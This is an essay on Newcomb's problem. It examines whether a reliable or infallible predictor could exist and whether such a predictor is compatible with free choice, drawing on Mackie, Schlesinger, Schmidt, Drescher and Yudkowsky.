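# Is a reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem possible, and does it rule out free choice?

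## Newcomb's problem and the three claims that it cannot arise

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A person, the chooser, faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor studied the chooser and forecast the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this except the forecast, and the contents can no longer change.

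| | Predictor expected one-boxing (closed box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (closed box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most of the writing on Newcomb's problem is about which option to choose. A smaller literature, whose best-known contributors are J. L. Mackie and George Schlesinger, holds that nobody could ever face the choice. This doubt is natural, and the question "Could there even be such a predictor?" appears in the MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) lecture notes before either argument about the boxes. The answer depends a good deal on how accurate the problem requires the predictor to be.

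### The two arguments

One-boxers argue from the predictor's record that someone who takes only the closed box will almost certainly leave with $1 million, while someone who takes both will almost certainly leave with $1,000. Two-boxers argue that the predictor has already finished, so the closed box is either full or empty, and in either column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

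Decision theorists have general rules that match these arguments. Followers of evidential decision theory pick the act that is the best evidence of good results, weighing each outcome by its probability given the act, so they one-box. Followers of causal decision theory pick the act they expect to cause the best results. They disregard whatever an act merely reveals about the past, so they two-box.

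A second example makes disregarding evidence look less perverse. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, use R. A. Fisher's old hypothesis that smoking does not cause lung cancer, but that a defective gene causes both. If that were true (it is not), smoking would be evidence that the smoker had the gene, but quitting would not change the gene. Such a gene is a common cause, meaning an earlier state that produces two later events, so that they tend to occur together although neither causes the other. Causal decision theorists see the closed box in the same way, because some earlier state of the chooser's brain led to the forecast and will also lead to the choice.

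### How accurate the predictor has to be

Nozick did not require a perfect predictor. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig 1987) relates that he described a being in whose powers we have "enormous confidence" and who has never yet predicted wrongly. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) quotes his remark that the predictor must be "almost certain to be correct". It also reports, citing *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford 2010), that Newcomb did not insist on a perfect predictor either.

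A predictor that has never been wrong may still be capable of error. An infallible predictor cannot be wrong, so two of the four outcomes in the table, $0 and $1,001,000, can never happen. A reliable predictor is right often enough to matter, whichever choice the chooser makes, but all four outcomes remain possible and a chooser occasionally gets $1,001,000.

To see how often is often enough, let p be the probability that the forecast is right, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxers get the million when the forecast is right and nothing when it is wrong, so their average payoff is 1,000,000p. Two-boxers always get the $1,000, and they get the million only when the forecast is wrong, which makes 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000. One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation (the average payoff given that choice) when

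1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

2,000,000p > 1,001,000

p > 0.5005.

In evidential decision theory, the expected payoff at p = 0.9 is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. Even at p = 0.51, one-boxing is ahead, by $510,000 to $491,000. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing at every value of p, because taking both boxes always adds $1,000. The two theories therefore disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. The value of p above which one-boxing has the higher expected payoff depends on the prizes, and rises to 0.55 if the large prize is only ten times the small one.

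Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were 60% accurate. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do, and points out that several later philosophers, including Arif Ahmed, use a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Whether or not Neal is right about behaviour at 60%, the theories still give different answers at 90%, so a proof that nobody can foresee a choice with certainty would not settle the dispute between them.

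### Why overall accuracy is not enough

A predictor can be right 90% of the time without creating Newcomb's problem. Suppose 90% of people one-box and the predictor guesses "one box" every time. It is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, which makes it right 90% of the time. But the closed box is always full, so a person's choice is no evidence about what is in it. One-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000, so even a follower of evidential decision theory should take both boxes.

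The philosopher Isaac Levi raised this difficulty in 1975, and Schmidtz and Wright explain the error behind it. In the example, the probability that a person one-boxes given a forecast of one-boxing is 0.9. The decision depends instead on the probability of that forecast given that the person one-boxes, which the first probability does not determine. Let a be the probability that the closed box is full given one-boxing, and b the probability that it is full given two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when 1,000,000a exceeds 1,000,000b + 1,000, or when a − b is greater than 0.001. A predictor who is 90% accurate about both kinds of chooser has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a difference of 0.8. For the predictor who always guesses the majority choice, a and b are both 1, so the difference is zero.

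Similarly, in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) had 201 people play five rounds of a version with $1 for certain and either $3 or nothing in the second box. The participants believed that an AI was predicting their choices, but the "AI" gave the same forecast every round, one-boxing for one group and two-boxing for the other. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because participants who kept finding the second box empty increasingly took both boxes. Anyone who looked only at the accuracy would have thought that the system was learning to predict the players.

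The same calculation also shows that an ordinary predictor can pass the test. Neal describes one who sorts people into groups by education, height and similar traits, and who knows how often each group one-boxes. In one example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor guesses "one box" for everyone in the smaller group and for about 14% of the larger group, chosen at random. Those guesses are right for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, so one-boxing is worth $770,000 on average and two-boxing $231,000. Since 85% of people in this population two-box, a predictor who always guessed "two boxes" would be right more often overall (85% against 77%), but would not be a Newcomb predictor, because it would be wrong about every one-boxer.

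Ahmed has written that Newcomb's problem "never has faced and never will face any real person". That may well be right as a forecast. Neal's predictor would have to stage fake games to learn how each group behaves, since people's answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide, and Neal concedes that money and ethics make this unlikely. But the predictor needs only existing technology, and there is a little evidence that the patterns it would rely on exist. In a study published in 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 subjects that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. No such program existed, but they later found that a simple rule applied to those answers would have correctly predicted about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 responses, so its true accuracy is probably lower, as Neal says,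 though it would have to be much lower to reach 50.05%.

Neal's scheme works only if the chooser does not know too much. In a story that Neal borrows from Viger, Hefer and Viger, an oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and Cassandra leaves the closed box empty because such students nearly always two-box. A contestant who knows this about her fellow students can work out that the box is empty before she decides. Her choice then adds no information about its contents, and Cassandra's 99% record with the public is irrelevant to her. In a proper Newcomb problem, the predictor's accuracy has to hold given everything the chooser knows, including what they have noticed about their own leanings.

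### Incoherence, backward causation and the loss of free choice

In 1974 Martin Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick, who had read the letters readers sent about an earlier column on the problem. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing, 37 favoured two-boxing, and five proposed some form of cheating. Thirteen called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and another four argued that the predictor cannot exist because assuming one leads to a logical contradiction. In total, 17 of the 148, about 11%, rejected the situation itself.

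The critics had different objections. George Fredericks, a physicist, objected that the predictor would need to know about every light signal due to reach the chooser's eyes, and would have to gather that knowledge faster than light. This is a fair objection to a predictor who needs complete information, but Neal's predictor needs only a questionnaire and a tape measure. The philosophical objections amount to three claims, each of which needs its own proof.

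The boldest claim is that the predictor is **logically incoherent**. Defending it requires deriving a contradiction from the description of the game alone, without physics or psychology. Schlesinger's conclusion, in Craig's summary, was that an infallible predictor cannot exist. Even if that is right, it applies to a reliable predictor only if the contradiction remains when the predictor is allowed some mistakes. It is hard to see how it could in general. Neal's predictor amounts to a table of frequencies, and 5% of one group and 55% of another can take one box without contradiction. It remains open whether a particular chooser who reasons about the predictor could defeat even a reliable forecast.

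The second claim is that the predictor would need **backward causation**, a later event causing an earlier one. Mackie, as Craig reports, thought that one-boxing would make sense if the choice caused the earlier forecast, which then determined the money. To prove from this that the predictor is impossible, a defender must show both that only the choice itself could make the forecast match it and that backward causation never happens. Nozick set influence from the future aside at the outset, and in Gardner's column he suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains. The state of a person's brain would then be a common cause of the forecast and the choice, which is enough for a reliable predictor.

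For a predictor to be infallible, an earlier state must fix the choice completely. Determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, implies that such a state exists, but not that anyone could read it. Some of Gardner's correspondents reversed the argument and said that if someone did set up the game, we might have to revise our views about backward causation. Craig, who identifies the predictor with God, denies that even foreknowledge involves backward causation. On Craig's account, the choice makes a proposition about the future true and God knows all true propositions, but making a proposition true is not a way of causing anything.

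The third claim is that the predictor is **incompatible with free choice**. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) reports the bluntest version, that if the predictor exists you have no free will, so there is no point in worrying about which boxes to take. Don Locke argued that once an infallible predictor has made a forecast, the chooser cannot do anything other than what was forecast. This would show that a predictor and a free chooser cannot coexist, but not that the predictor is impossible. It would rule out Newcomb's problem only if the problem needs a free chooser. The problem does need something like one, because advice about which boxes to take is useless to a person without an open choice, meaning one that their own deliberation can still settle.

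The usual argument for the claim is that prediction implies determinism, and that determinism rules out choice. Nozick criticized both steps in the 1974 column. Predictability does not imply determinism, because a predictor might see ahead in time, or an uncaused choice might cause the earlier forecast. Nor does determinism imply predictability, since the laws might be of a kind that no procedure can compute. On the second step, Nozick observed that the predictor appears to predict choices, and that nobody has explained what makes an act free besides being uncaused, which is clearly not enough. Compatibilists reject the second step outright, because they hold that a determined choice can still be free. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed discusses a close relative of compatibilism, soft determinism, on which an agent freely does what the distant past and the laws have already settled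 she will do.

This is the only one of the three claims that has any force against a predictor who is merely reliable. A predictor who is right 77% of the time poses a negligible threat to freedom, and many people could predict a close friend's choices about that well without anyone feeling less free. But the readers who complained to *Scientific American* had almost certain prediction in mind, and Locke thought that the predictor's record alone was reason to doubt that one has any choice, or at least any freedom one is likely to use. High accuracy alone does not settle whether the chooser is free, because it can come about in different ways. A predictor might be right because they can foresee how the chooser will weigh the two arguments, in which case the weighing still decides the choice. Or they might be right because something else fixes the choice, so that the chooser's reasoning makes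 no difference.

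## Mackie's seers and Schlesinger's unpredictable chooser

How far a good predictor threatens free choice depends on how the predictor gets its predictions right. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) went through the possible explanations of the predictor's record and asked what the chooser should do under each. He called the predictor a "seer" and the chooser a "player". He also cut the large prize to $10,000 because he thought a million might do its winner more harm than good. This raises the accuracy threshold to 55% but makes little difference to the argument.

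Mackie's cases fall into four groups.

| Group | Why the predictor has been right | What the chooser should do | What the paradox lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice affects the box | A hidden trapdoor removes the money if the chooser takes both boxes | One-box | Contents that the choice cannot change |
| | The choice causes the earlier forecast | One-box | The same |
| | The predictor learns from each round of a repeated game | One-box | Later boxes that the choice cannot change |
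| Something fixes the choice beforehand | The predictor hypnotizes people into matching the forecast | Two-box, if only they could | An open choice |
| | The predictor has an infallible psychology | Advice is pointless | An open choice |
| The chooser can shape their character before the forecast | The predictor reads character and cannot be fooled | Become a one-boxer | A forecast that the chooser cannot influence |
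| | The predictor reads character and can be fooled | Look like a one-boxer, then take both | A record that holds for this chooser |
| The record no longer bears on this choice | Luck | Two-box | A reason to trust the forecast |
| | Hypnosis or psychology that a few people escape | Two-box | The same, for those few |

The hypnotist's victims have no open choice. They could understand the two-boxer's argument perfectly and still take one box, because the hypnotist has already decided which boxes they will take.

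Where the predictor can be fooled, Mackie says it is best to be someone who sincerely seems to be a one-boxer, and perhaps even intends to be one, but changes their mind at the last minute. In a repeated game, this person must turn up each time as "a reformed character" and then give in to temptation again. Where escape from the hypnotist or psychologist is possible but rare, Mackie points out that two-boxing is hardest when the money is in the box, because the predictor put it there on account of the chooser being hypnotized, or disposed, to take only that box.

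Mackie concludes that the paradoxical situation, as people intend it, "simply cannot occur". The paradox needs a choice that is still open, a box that the choice cannot affect, and a track record that gives the chooser good reason to expect a correct forecast this time. Every case in the table lacks at least one of these. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, summarize Mackie's thesis as the claim that any conceivable explanation of the predictor's reliability makes the structure of the problem incoherent.

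Mackie claims that no explanation of the predictor's record can leave all three features in place, so a single explanation that does would refute him. His claim doesn't rule out reliable predictors, since a conjuror could achieve a perfect record by using a trapdoor.

### Backward causation and the common cause

Backward causation takes up only one row of the table, and Mackie's argument does not depend on whether it is possible. If the choice did cause the forecast, the chooser should take one box and the paradox would disappear. A writer in the New Statesman (2025) reached the same view after conversations with the philosopher Huw Price. The article also reports that quantum mechanics requires backward causation, or is at least compatible with it.

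The evidence for backward causation is thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001, revised 2025) notes that physicists and philosophers sometimes invoke the idea to explain quantum experiments, but that no observed phenomenon seems to require it. The entry also clears up a common confusion by explaining that a later cause would only have to help make the past what it was, just as an ordinary cause helps make the future what it will be. It would not have to make the past different from what it was.

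The philosopher Max Black had argued in 1956 that backward causation is impossible. To apply his argument to the boxes, suppose that taking both boxes causes the predictor to have left the closed box empty. Someone who can see that the box is empty could then bribe the chooser to take only that box, and the supposed effect would have happened without its supposed cause. Defenders of backward causation reply either that such interference shows only that the cause was absent on that occasion, or that every attempt to interfere would fail. These replies may save the concept, but they give no reason to think that a real predictor works this way.

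A real predictor would not need backward causation, because it could rely on a common cause, as Nozick's brain-measuring visitor from another planet does. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak 2005) quotes Ellery Eells, who thought that any plausible account of successful prediction must involve a common cause. In Mackie's table the visitor is a psychologist, so Mackie's conclusion depends on what he says about psychologists.

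Mackie says that advice cannot determine the choice when the predictor is an infallible psychologist, because the chooser's character has fixed it in advance. But advice can still make a difference if the chooser is someone who listens to both arguments and acts on the one they find better. The brain state that the predictor reads then leads to the choice through that listening. If the other argument had been more convincing, the same character would have produced the other choice, and a competent psychologist would have predicted it. The hypnotist's victims, by contrast, take the same boxes whatever they hear. Mackie groups the two cases together because something earlier settles the outcome in both. Anyone who thinks that an open choice requires the past to leave both outcomes possible will agree with him, but grouping the cases this way does not prove that premise.

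Mackie's treatment of the fallible psychologist has a different fault, which is that it offers a respectable solution to Newcomb's problem but does not show that the problem cannot arise. Mackie says that if a few people have escaped the forecast, the chooser should take both boxes. Causal decision theorists agree. Evidential decision theorists do not, and they have a case, because a record can be strong evidence without being a guarantee. In Nozick's original story, as Craig relates it, the people who have already played include many "shrewdies" who took both boxes for exactly the two-boxer's reason, and they all went home with $1,000. Nozick adds that a bystander should bet at high odds that the next two-boxer will get only $1,000, and that the chooser ought to offer that bet too. A chooser who means to escape the forecast would need some reason to think that she differs from the shrewdies.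 Without one, the record bears on her choice, her deliberation is still open, and she cannot change what is in the box. All three features are therefore present, and the two arguments still conflict.

Slezak thinks the common cause explanation fails for another reason. Slezak argues that the brain state that matters is the one at the moment of decision, which cannot cause an earlier forecast unless causation runs backwards. If the predictor scanned the brain earlier, the chooser might do something else between the scan and the decision. Simon Burgess advises committing to one-boxing before the scan, while the chooser can still influence the common cause. This is close to Mackie's case of the person who shapes their own character, and Burgess denies that the commitment is meant to trick the predictor. Slezak answers that a reliable predictor would anticipate any trick, so no causal explanation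 of the story works. Following Richard Jeffrey, Slezak compares the story to Escher's endless staircase.

There is a gap between the scan and the choice, but it is an objection only to an infallible predictor. Slezak's own predictor is right 95% of the time, so one chooser in twenty can act after the scan in a way it did not reveal. The earlier state was a good enough guide to the other nineteen. Slezak has to stipulate that the link between choice and forecast is occult to conclude that no causal explanation fits it, and Nozick's version contains no such stipulation.

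### Schlesinger's well-wisher

George Schlesinger went further than Mackie and denied the predictor's powers outright. His argument starts from a detail in Nozick's paper. Suppose the closed box has a transparent side facing away from the chooser, and a friend sitting on that side can see whether the million is in the box. Whatever the friend sees, the friend hopes the chooser will take both boxes, and the chooser knows this.

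Craig's account of Schlesinger's 1974 paper and the summary in Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, together suggest an argument like this:

1. Whatever is in the closed box, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone.
2. A well-wisher who can see inside would therefore always advise taking both.
3. A well-informed well-wisher advises what is in the chooser's best interests, so taking both is in the chooser's best interests.
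4. If the predictor is virtually infallible, taking only the closed box is in the chooser's best interests.
5. These conclusions contradict each other, so something in the story is impossible.

Schlesinger then asks which part to give up, and he rejects the predictor's power. It is obviously possible to put two boxes in front of a person. The predictor's power is the only element that nobody has directly observed, since people infer it from past successes. He adds that no evidence could ever establish it.

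In his 1980 book *Aspects of Time*, Schlesinger also appealed to the predictor's own judgment. He argued that the predictor sealed the boxes and so knows what is in them. If asked whether the chooser would lose anything by taking both, the predictor would have to answer no.

The well-wisher's advice is hard to dismiss. One possible way to reject it is to deny that the closed box is definitely either full or empty before someone opens it. Kalelkar, a reader of Gardner's column, proposed this by analogy with quantum mechanics. Nozick replied in Scientific American that the problem would then change significantly if someone had been staring into the back of the box for a week, and it does not seem to.

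The chooser in Newcomb's problem cannot see the money but knows what the friend who can see it would advise, because the advice is the same whatever the friend sees. In other cases where a friend knows more, advice that is good for someone with the extra information can often be bad for someone without it. A friend who has seen an opponent's cards, for example, might sensibly tell a poker player to call with a hand that the player should otherwise fold, but the player does not know what the friend would say.

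The fourth step is the weak one, and causal decision theorists reject it without doubting the predictor. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) wrote of taking both boxes, "If I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". On this view the well-wisher and the predictor are both right, and two-boxers nearly always find the closed box empty. They are unlucky in what the predictor foresaw about them, but taking one box would not have helped. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whom Slezak quotes, concluded that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays for predicted irrationality, "the irrationality will be richly rewarded". Slezak finds that conclusion irritating, but it is not a contradiction. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells even reject the dominance principle behind the standard two-boxing argument, but still defend two-boxing against a predictor whom the chooser knows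 to be "uncannily good".

One-boxers can also block the contradiction, but only by taking a position that is harder to defend. An evidential decision theorist who faces a reliable predictor takes one box. If the friend called out that the box was full, she would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes. If the friend called out that it was empty, she would compare nothing with $1,000 and also take both. So she prefers one box while knowing that either piece of news would reverse her preference. This is strange, and causal decision theorists consider it a serious fault in evidential decision theory. If they are right, the theory gives bad advice, but nothing follows about how well anyone can predict.

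Craig, a one-boxer, tries to use the well-wisher to support one-boxing. He argues that a friend who saw the million and trusted the predictor would be glad, knowing that the chooser was about to take one box. If the chooser were going to take both, the predictor would have foreseen it and the money would not be there. Craig even concludes that if the chooser could see the million and took both boxes anyway, the million would turn out to have been a hallucination, or unreal in some other way. This conclusion is unnecessary if the predictor is merely reliable, because the predictor would have made a mistake and the chooser would get $1,001,000.

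If Schlesinger's argument worked, it would also rule out a case of Nozick's that contains no predictor. A man knows that his father was either S, who had a fatal hereditary disease, or T, who did not. The disease also makes people intellectually inclined. The man is choosing between graduate school and baseball, and slightly prefers graduate school. Nozick values graduate school at −20 and baseball at −25 if S was the father, and at 100 and 95 if T was. A friend who had read the birth records would recommend graduate school either way. Yet graduate students are more likely to have the disease, and so have worse prospects on average. By Schlesinger's reasoning this too should be a contradiction, and we should conclude that no gene could cause both the disease and the intellectual inclination, which we clearly should not. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball to avoid a disease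 that one either already has or does not have.

If step 4 rests on average payoffs, the argument applies to any predictor above the 50.05% threshold, not just a virtually infallible one. Schlesinger would then have shown that nobody can foresee choices even slightly better than chance. The limit would also vary with the prize. A predictor who was right 54% of the time would be possible in Mackie's game, where the threshold is 55%, but impossible in Nozick's. How well a person can be predicted cannot depend in this way on the amount of money in a box. Schlesinger could avoid this result by restricting step 4 to a predictor who cannot err, but then the argument would not apply to one who is reliable but fallible.

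The claim that no record could establish the predictor's skill fails because the argument for it fails. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin has about one chance in a million of getting twenty choices in a row right. If a predictor did this with a mixture of one-boxers and two-boxers, luck would be a poor explanation. Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem* says Schlesinger's underlying view is that voluntary choices are inherently unpredictable. But if that is a premise, the boxes don't support it, and it must be weighed against evidence such as the 70% accuracy of Shafir and Tversky's rule.

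### Can the chooser know that the forecast will match?

Maitzen and Wilson, who endorse neither option, argue that the description of the game is incoherent. The chooser must believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes they will take in some particular circumstances. If the chooser has never heard of the forecast in those circumstances, taking both boxes is trivially right. So the circumstances must include the chooser's belief that the predictor has forecast how many boxes they will take, and the circumstances of that forecast must be specified in turn. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that a full description would be infinitely long and that nobody understands the problem.

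But a description can refer to itself without being infinitely long. An experimenter could write on a page of rules that someone has forecast what each reader of that page will do. The forecast is then about a definite event, which is what the person does after reading the page. Naito and Shirado's participants played under rules roughly like these and had no trouble choosing. Election pollsters similarly forecast the votes of people who have read the polls.

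In 2025 Coelho, on the blog thiagovscoelho, revived Mackie's verdict with an argument about knowledge that uses a notion from Terence Horgan, who defends one-boxing. Horgan's one-boxer knows that the forecast will almost certainly match the act, without relying on any evidence about which act it will be. Horgan calls this act-independent knowledge, and it lets the one-boxer set aside the outcomes in which the predictor errs. Coelho denies that such knowledge is possible. To know "I will act as predicted", the chooser must know both what the forecast was and what they will do, and the second is knowledge about the act.

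This is false as a general claim about knowledge. A person can know that a photocopy matches the original without having read either. Someone who knows how calculators work can be sure that two identical ones given the same long multiplication will show the same answer, even if they have no idea what that answer is.

Coelho partly concedes the point. He allows that knowledge that the forecast will match the act could rest on a law or mechanism that links the causes of the two. But he argues that if the mechanism bypasses deliberation, the chooser has no decision to make. If the chooser still decides by deliberating, either act remains possible, and the chooser can no longer know in advance that the forecast will match.

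The first half is right, and it repeats the case of Mackie's hypnotist. The second half conflates two kinds of openness. While a calculator is working, its answer is open in the sense that nobody has seen it and the calculator has yet to produce it. That doesn't mean the other calculator, doing the same calculation, might show a different answer. A chooser who is still deliberating doesn't know the result either. If the predictor has modelled the same deliberation, the chooser can be confident that the two results agree, while still having to reach one of them. With a fallible predictor, the chooser needs even less to expect agreement, only a record of success with people who were also deliberating.

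Coelho could answer that a person is not a calculator, and that real deliberation could go either way right up to the end, whatever the state of the brain beforehand. The philosopher James Cargile thought in 1975 that even an infallible forecast left room for freedom. As Craig quotes him, the player "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice". That remark fits a predictor who looks into the future and sees the choice itself, but a psychologist or a brain scanner observes only the choice's causes. Coelho's dilemma has force against these predictors only if a choice settled by its causes cannot be open. Mackie needed the same premise for the infallible psychologist.

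## Choosing in a world where every choice is determined

Mackie held that a person whose choice is already determined has no open choice. One way to test this is to describe an infallible predictor in a deterministic world in enough detail to see what is left for the chooser to do. Schmidt (1998) does this in a short story in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*.

### Schmidt's dwarfs

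The story is set in a world of classical physics. A philosopher finds two open boxes. One holds a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty, but a note explains that it contains a cheque too small to see, for either £1,000,000 or nothing. The philosopher has one minute to take the £1,000 cheque before it burns. The tiny cheque is for £1,000,000 only if the people who wrote the note predicted that the philosopher would leave the £1,000.

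The writers call themselves dwarfs. They consist of particles far smaller than ours, so they can measure the positions and speeds of our particles very accurately and calculate where each will go, much as astronomers do with planets. Using decades of records, they can forecast every chemical and nuclear reaction in a human body for the next 24 hours, and therefore what the person will do. Beyond that, their forecasts become too imprecise. Schmidt needs the dwarfs' instruments as well as determinism because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* notes, some deterministic systems are very hard to predict.

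The dwarfs make their forecast 24 hours before the philosopher's minute runs out, and write the tiny cheque at once. They can also nudge our particles, but a nudge takes at least 24 hours and one minute to grow into anything as large as a nuclear reaction. If it grew faster, the dwarfs could make their own forecasts wrong. So news of the forecast can't reach the philosopher until a minute after the deadline, and nobody can find out what the dwarfs expect and then do the opposite.

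The same delay rules out causal loops. Even if we say a choice influences the tiny cheque, that influence reaches back at most 24 hours, and anything the dwarfs do in response takes longer than that to reach a human, so nobody can use the game to send a message to their own past. No matter or energy travels back in time either.

Schmidt still says that the player influences the past. The obvious objection is that the forecast and the choice have a common cause, the state of the player's particles a day earlier. Schmidt replies that in a deterministic world any two events have a common cause, the whole state of the universe at some earlier time, so by this reasoning nothing would ever cause anything.

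Schmidt then points to two ordinary signs of causation. The player leaves the £1,000 in order to have the million written on the other cheque, which makes the choice a means to an end. People would also hold the player responsible for the result. Schmidt imagines that robots replace the dwarfs as predictors and kill a dwarf whenever they foresee that the player will take the £1,000. He imagines a court convicting a player who knew this and took the money anyway. A technician who follows the particles could describe the same events without backward causation. Schmidt accepts that description too, but thinks most people living in such a world would prefer the one with backward causation.

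The earlier state of the universe turns on an ordinary light by causing someone to flip the switch. It produces the figure on the tiny cheque through the dwarfs' computer, without going through the player's choice. A causal decision theorist can therefore call the player's particles a common cause of the choice and the figure, and still hold that switches turn on lights. Whether to call the connection between the choice and the figure "influence" is largely a matter of words, and the predictor's existence does not depend on it.

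Schmidt proved that, for Newtonian point particles under reasonable conditions, accurate enough local measurements allow the prediction of any event. But he did not show that the dwarfs could calculate fast enough, or that their nudges could be weak enough to leave the forecasts intact and still strong enough to reach us eventually. He also concedes that physicists usually interpret quantum mechanics as indeterministic, so we probably don't live in a deterministic world. However, the claim that an infallible predictor is incoherent applies to every possible world, so one consistent story would refute it, and Schmidt's contains no evident contradiction.

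### Drescher's raised hand

Schmidt's philosopher feels "as free as ever" while staring at the boxes, but the feeling could be an illusion. The computer scientist Gary Drescher argued in his book *Good and Real* (2006) that a determined choice is still a real choice. His talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) gives a shorter version.

The argument starts with a simulated world whose program fixes everything that happens in it. A creature in this world has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would make it fall, so it moves right. It never moves left, because it considered what would happen if it did.

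Drescher says that choosing consists of comparing what would be the case under each act, then selecting an act by how desirable the results are. Objecting that no choice took place because the result was already settled is like saying that nobody added up a list of numbers because the total was already settled. In a passage of *Good and Real* that Clark quotes in a 2006 review, Drescher makes the same point about a motor, which really exerts force even if its motion was predetermined. A creature that skipped the comparison because the future is fixed would be more likely to go over a cliff.

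Drescher next supposes that the universe is deterministic and defines a property P of its total state at a moment. A state has P if and only if the laws of physics, applied to that state, lead to Drescher's right hand being up exactly a billion years later. If Drescher, on a whim, would like the state of the universe a billion years ago to have had P, he only needs to raise his right hand now, and if he would prefer that it lacked P, he keeps his hand down.

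Drescher agrees that raising his hand doesn't cause anything in the distant past. But he could not raise his hand and find that the past state had lacked P. He concludes that he has exactly as much choice about P as about his hand. Refusing to raise it on the ground that the past is unalterable would be the same mistake as refusing to step away from the cliff on the ground that the future is unalterable. Clark reports that the book calls this link between an act and a desired fact a "subjunctive means-end relation". The act is a means to the fact because the fact would hold if the act did, even though the act does not cause it.

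In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of the chooser and the surroundings, then runs a simulation of them faster than real time. If the simulation is perfect, three statements hold:

1. The chooser takes only the closed box if and only if the state in the snapshot was one that leads to one-boxing.
2. The predictor forecasts one-boxing if and only if the state was of that kind.
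3. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if and only if the predictor forecast one-boxing.

The million would therefore be there if the chooser took one box, but not if the chooser took both. Drescher takes one box for the same reason he raises his hand. He admits that such a predictor is physically a little implausible, but says it is logically possible as long as the simulation doesn't have to simulate itself. Keeping the large box opaque helps, because the chooser then can't react to the simulation's result. The dwarfs' slow nudges in Schmidt's story serve the same purpose.

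The raised hand is a good argument against fatalism, but Newcomb's problem needs a further argument. Drescher defined P, a fact about the past, in terms of his hand, so given determinism P always matches what he does with it. With a merely reliable predictor, statement 2 is only usually true. The link between choice and prediction then looks like a correlation, like the one between smoking and Fisher's hypothetical gene, and correlations do not generally justify acting for the sake of the past.

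Drescher needs a theory of "would" that implies the money would be different if the choice were different, but the gene would be the same. He says he has not presented one. A 2009 review of *Good and Real* on the Bayesian Investor blog objects that the subjunctive relation behaves much like causation, and that if it is not causation, it is hard to see why it should count for more than a correlation. Clark, who is sympathetic to the book, says the argument did not become intuitive on a first reading.

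The same gap appears in Drescher's discussion of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He argues that two perfectly rational players should cooperate, because each can expect the other to reason to the same answer. He says it is an open question whether a weaker form of the relation holds between less rational players. A fallible predictor raises a similar question. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) later tried to fill the gap by treating a decision as the output of a mathematical function. This distinguishes a predictor, which may have computed the same function, from a gene, which has not.

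### Yudkowsky's chooser inside physics

Drescher's creature chooses, but someone could still object that physics determines what it does and it only appears to choose. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) replies to this objection in the "Freedom and Necessity" section of *Timeless Decision Theory*.

He draws the objection as a diagram with two arrows pointing at a decision, one from physics and one from the agent. If physics fixes the decision, then anyone who knows all the physics learns nothing more by being told about the agent:

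p(decision | physics) = p(decision | physics, agent).

The arrow from the agent therefore seems redundant, but Yudkowsky argues that the diagram wrongly places the agent outside physics. A person's desires and reasoning are patterns in matter, as the airflow over a wing is. Engineers can explain a plane's flight by aerodynamics even though every atom in it obeys more basic laws, and nobody concludes that the airflow has no effect. In the same way, physics determines the choice through the chooser's deliberation. Yudkowsky further claims that if physics did not determine an outcome, human choice could not determine it either.

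For contrast, he imagines a world in which people's decisions really would make no difference. An alien Author writes a novel and has living people re-enact it, using hidden machines to keep events on course. The novel includes the Second World War. If Hitler declines his part, the machines alter his mind or give another German dreams of grandeur, so the war happens whatever anyone decides.

An ordinary deterministic world has no such machinery. The outcome is fixed, but it would have been different if the decisions had been different. Mackie's hypnotist is a small-scale Author, but Schmidt's dwarfs don't interfere with the player's reasoning between the forecast and the choice. They predict correctly because they have worked out what the player's reasoning will lead to.

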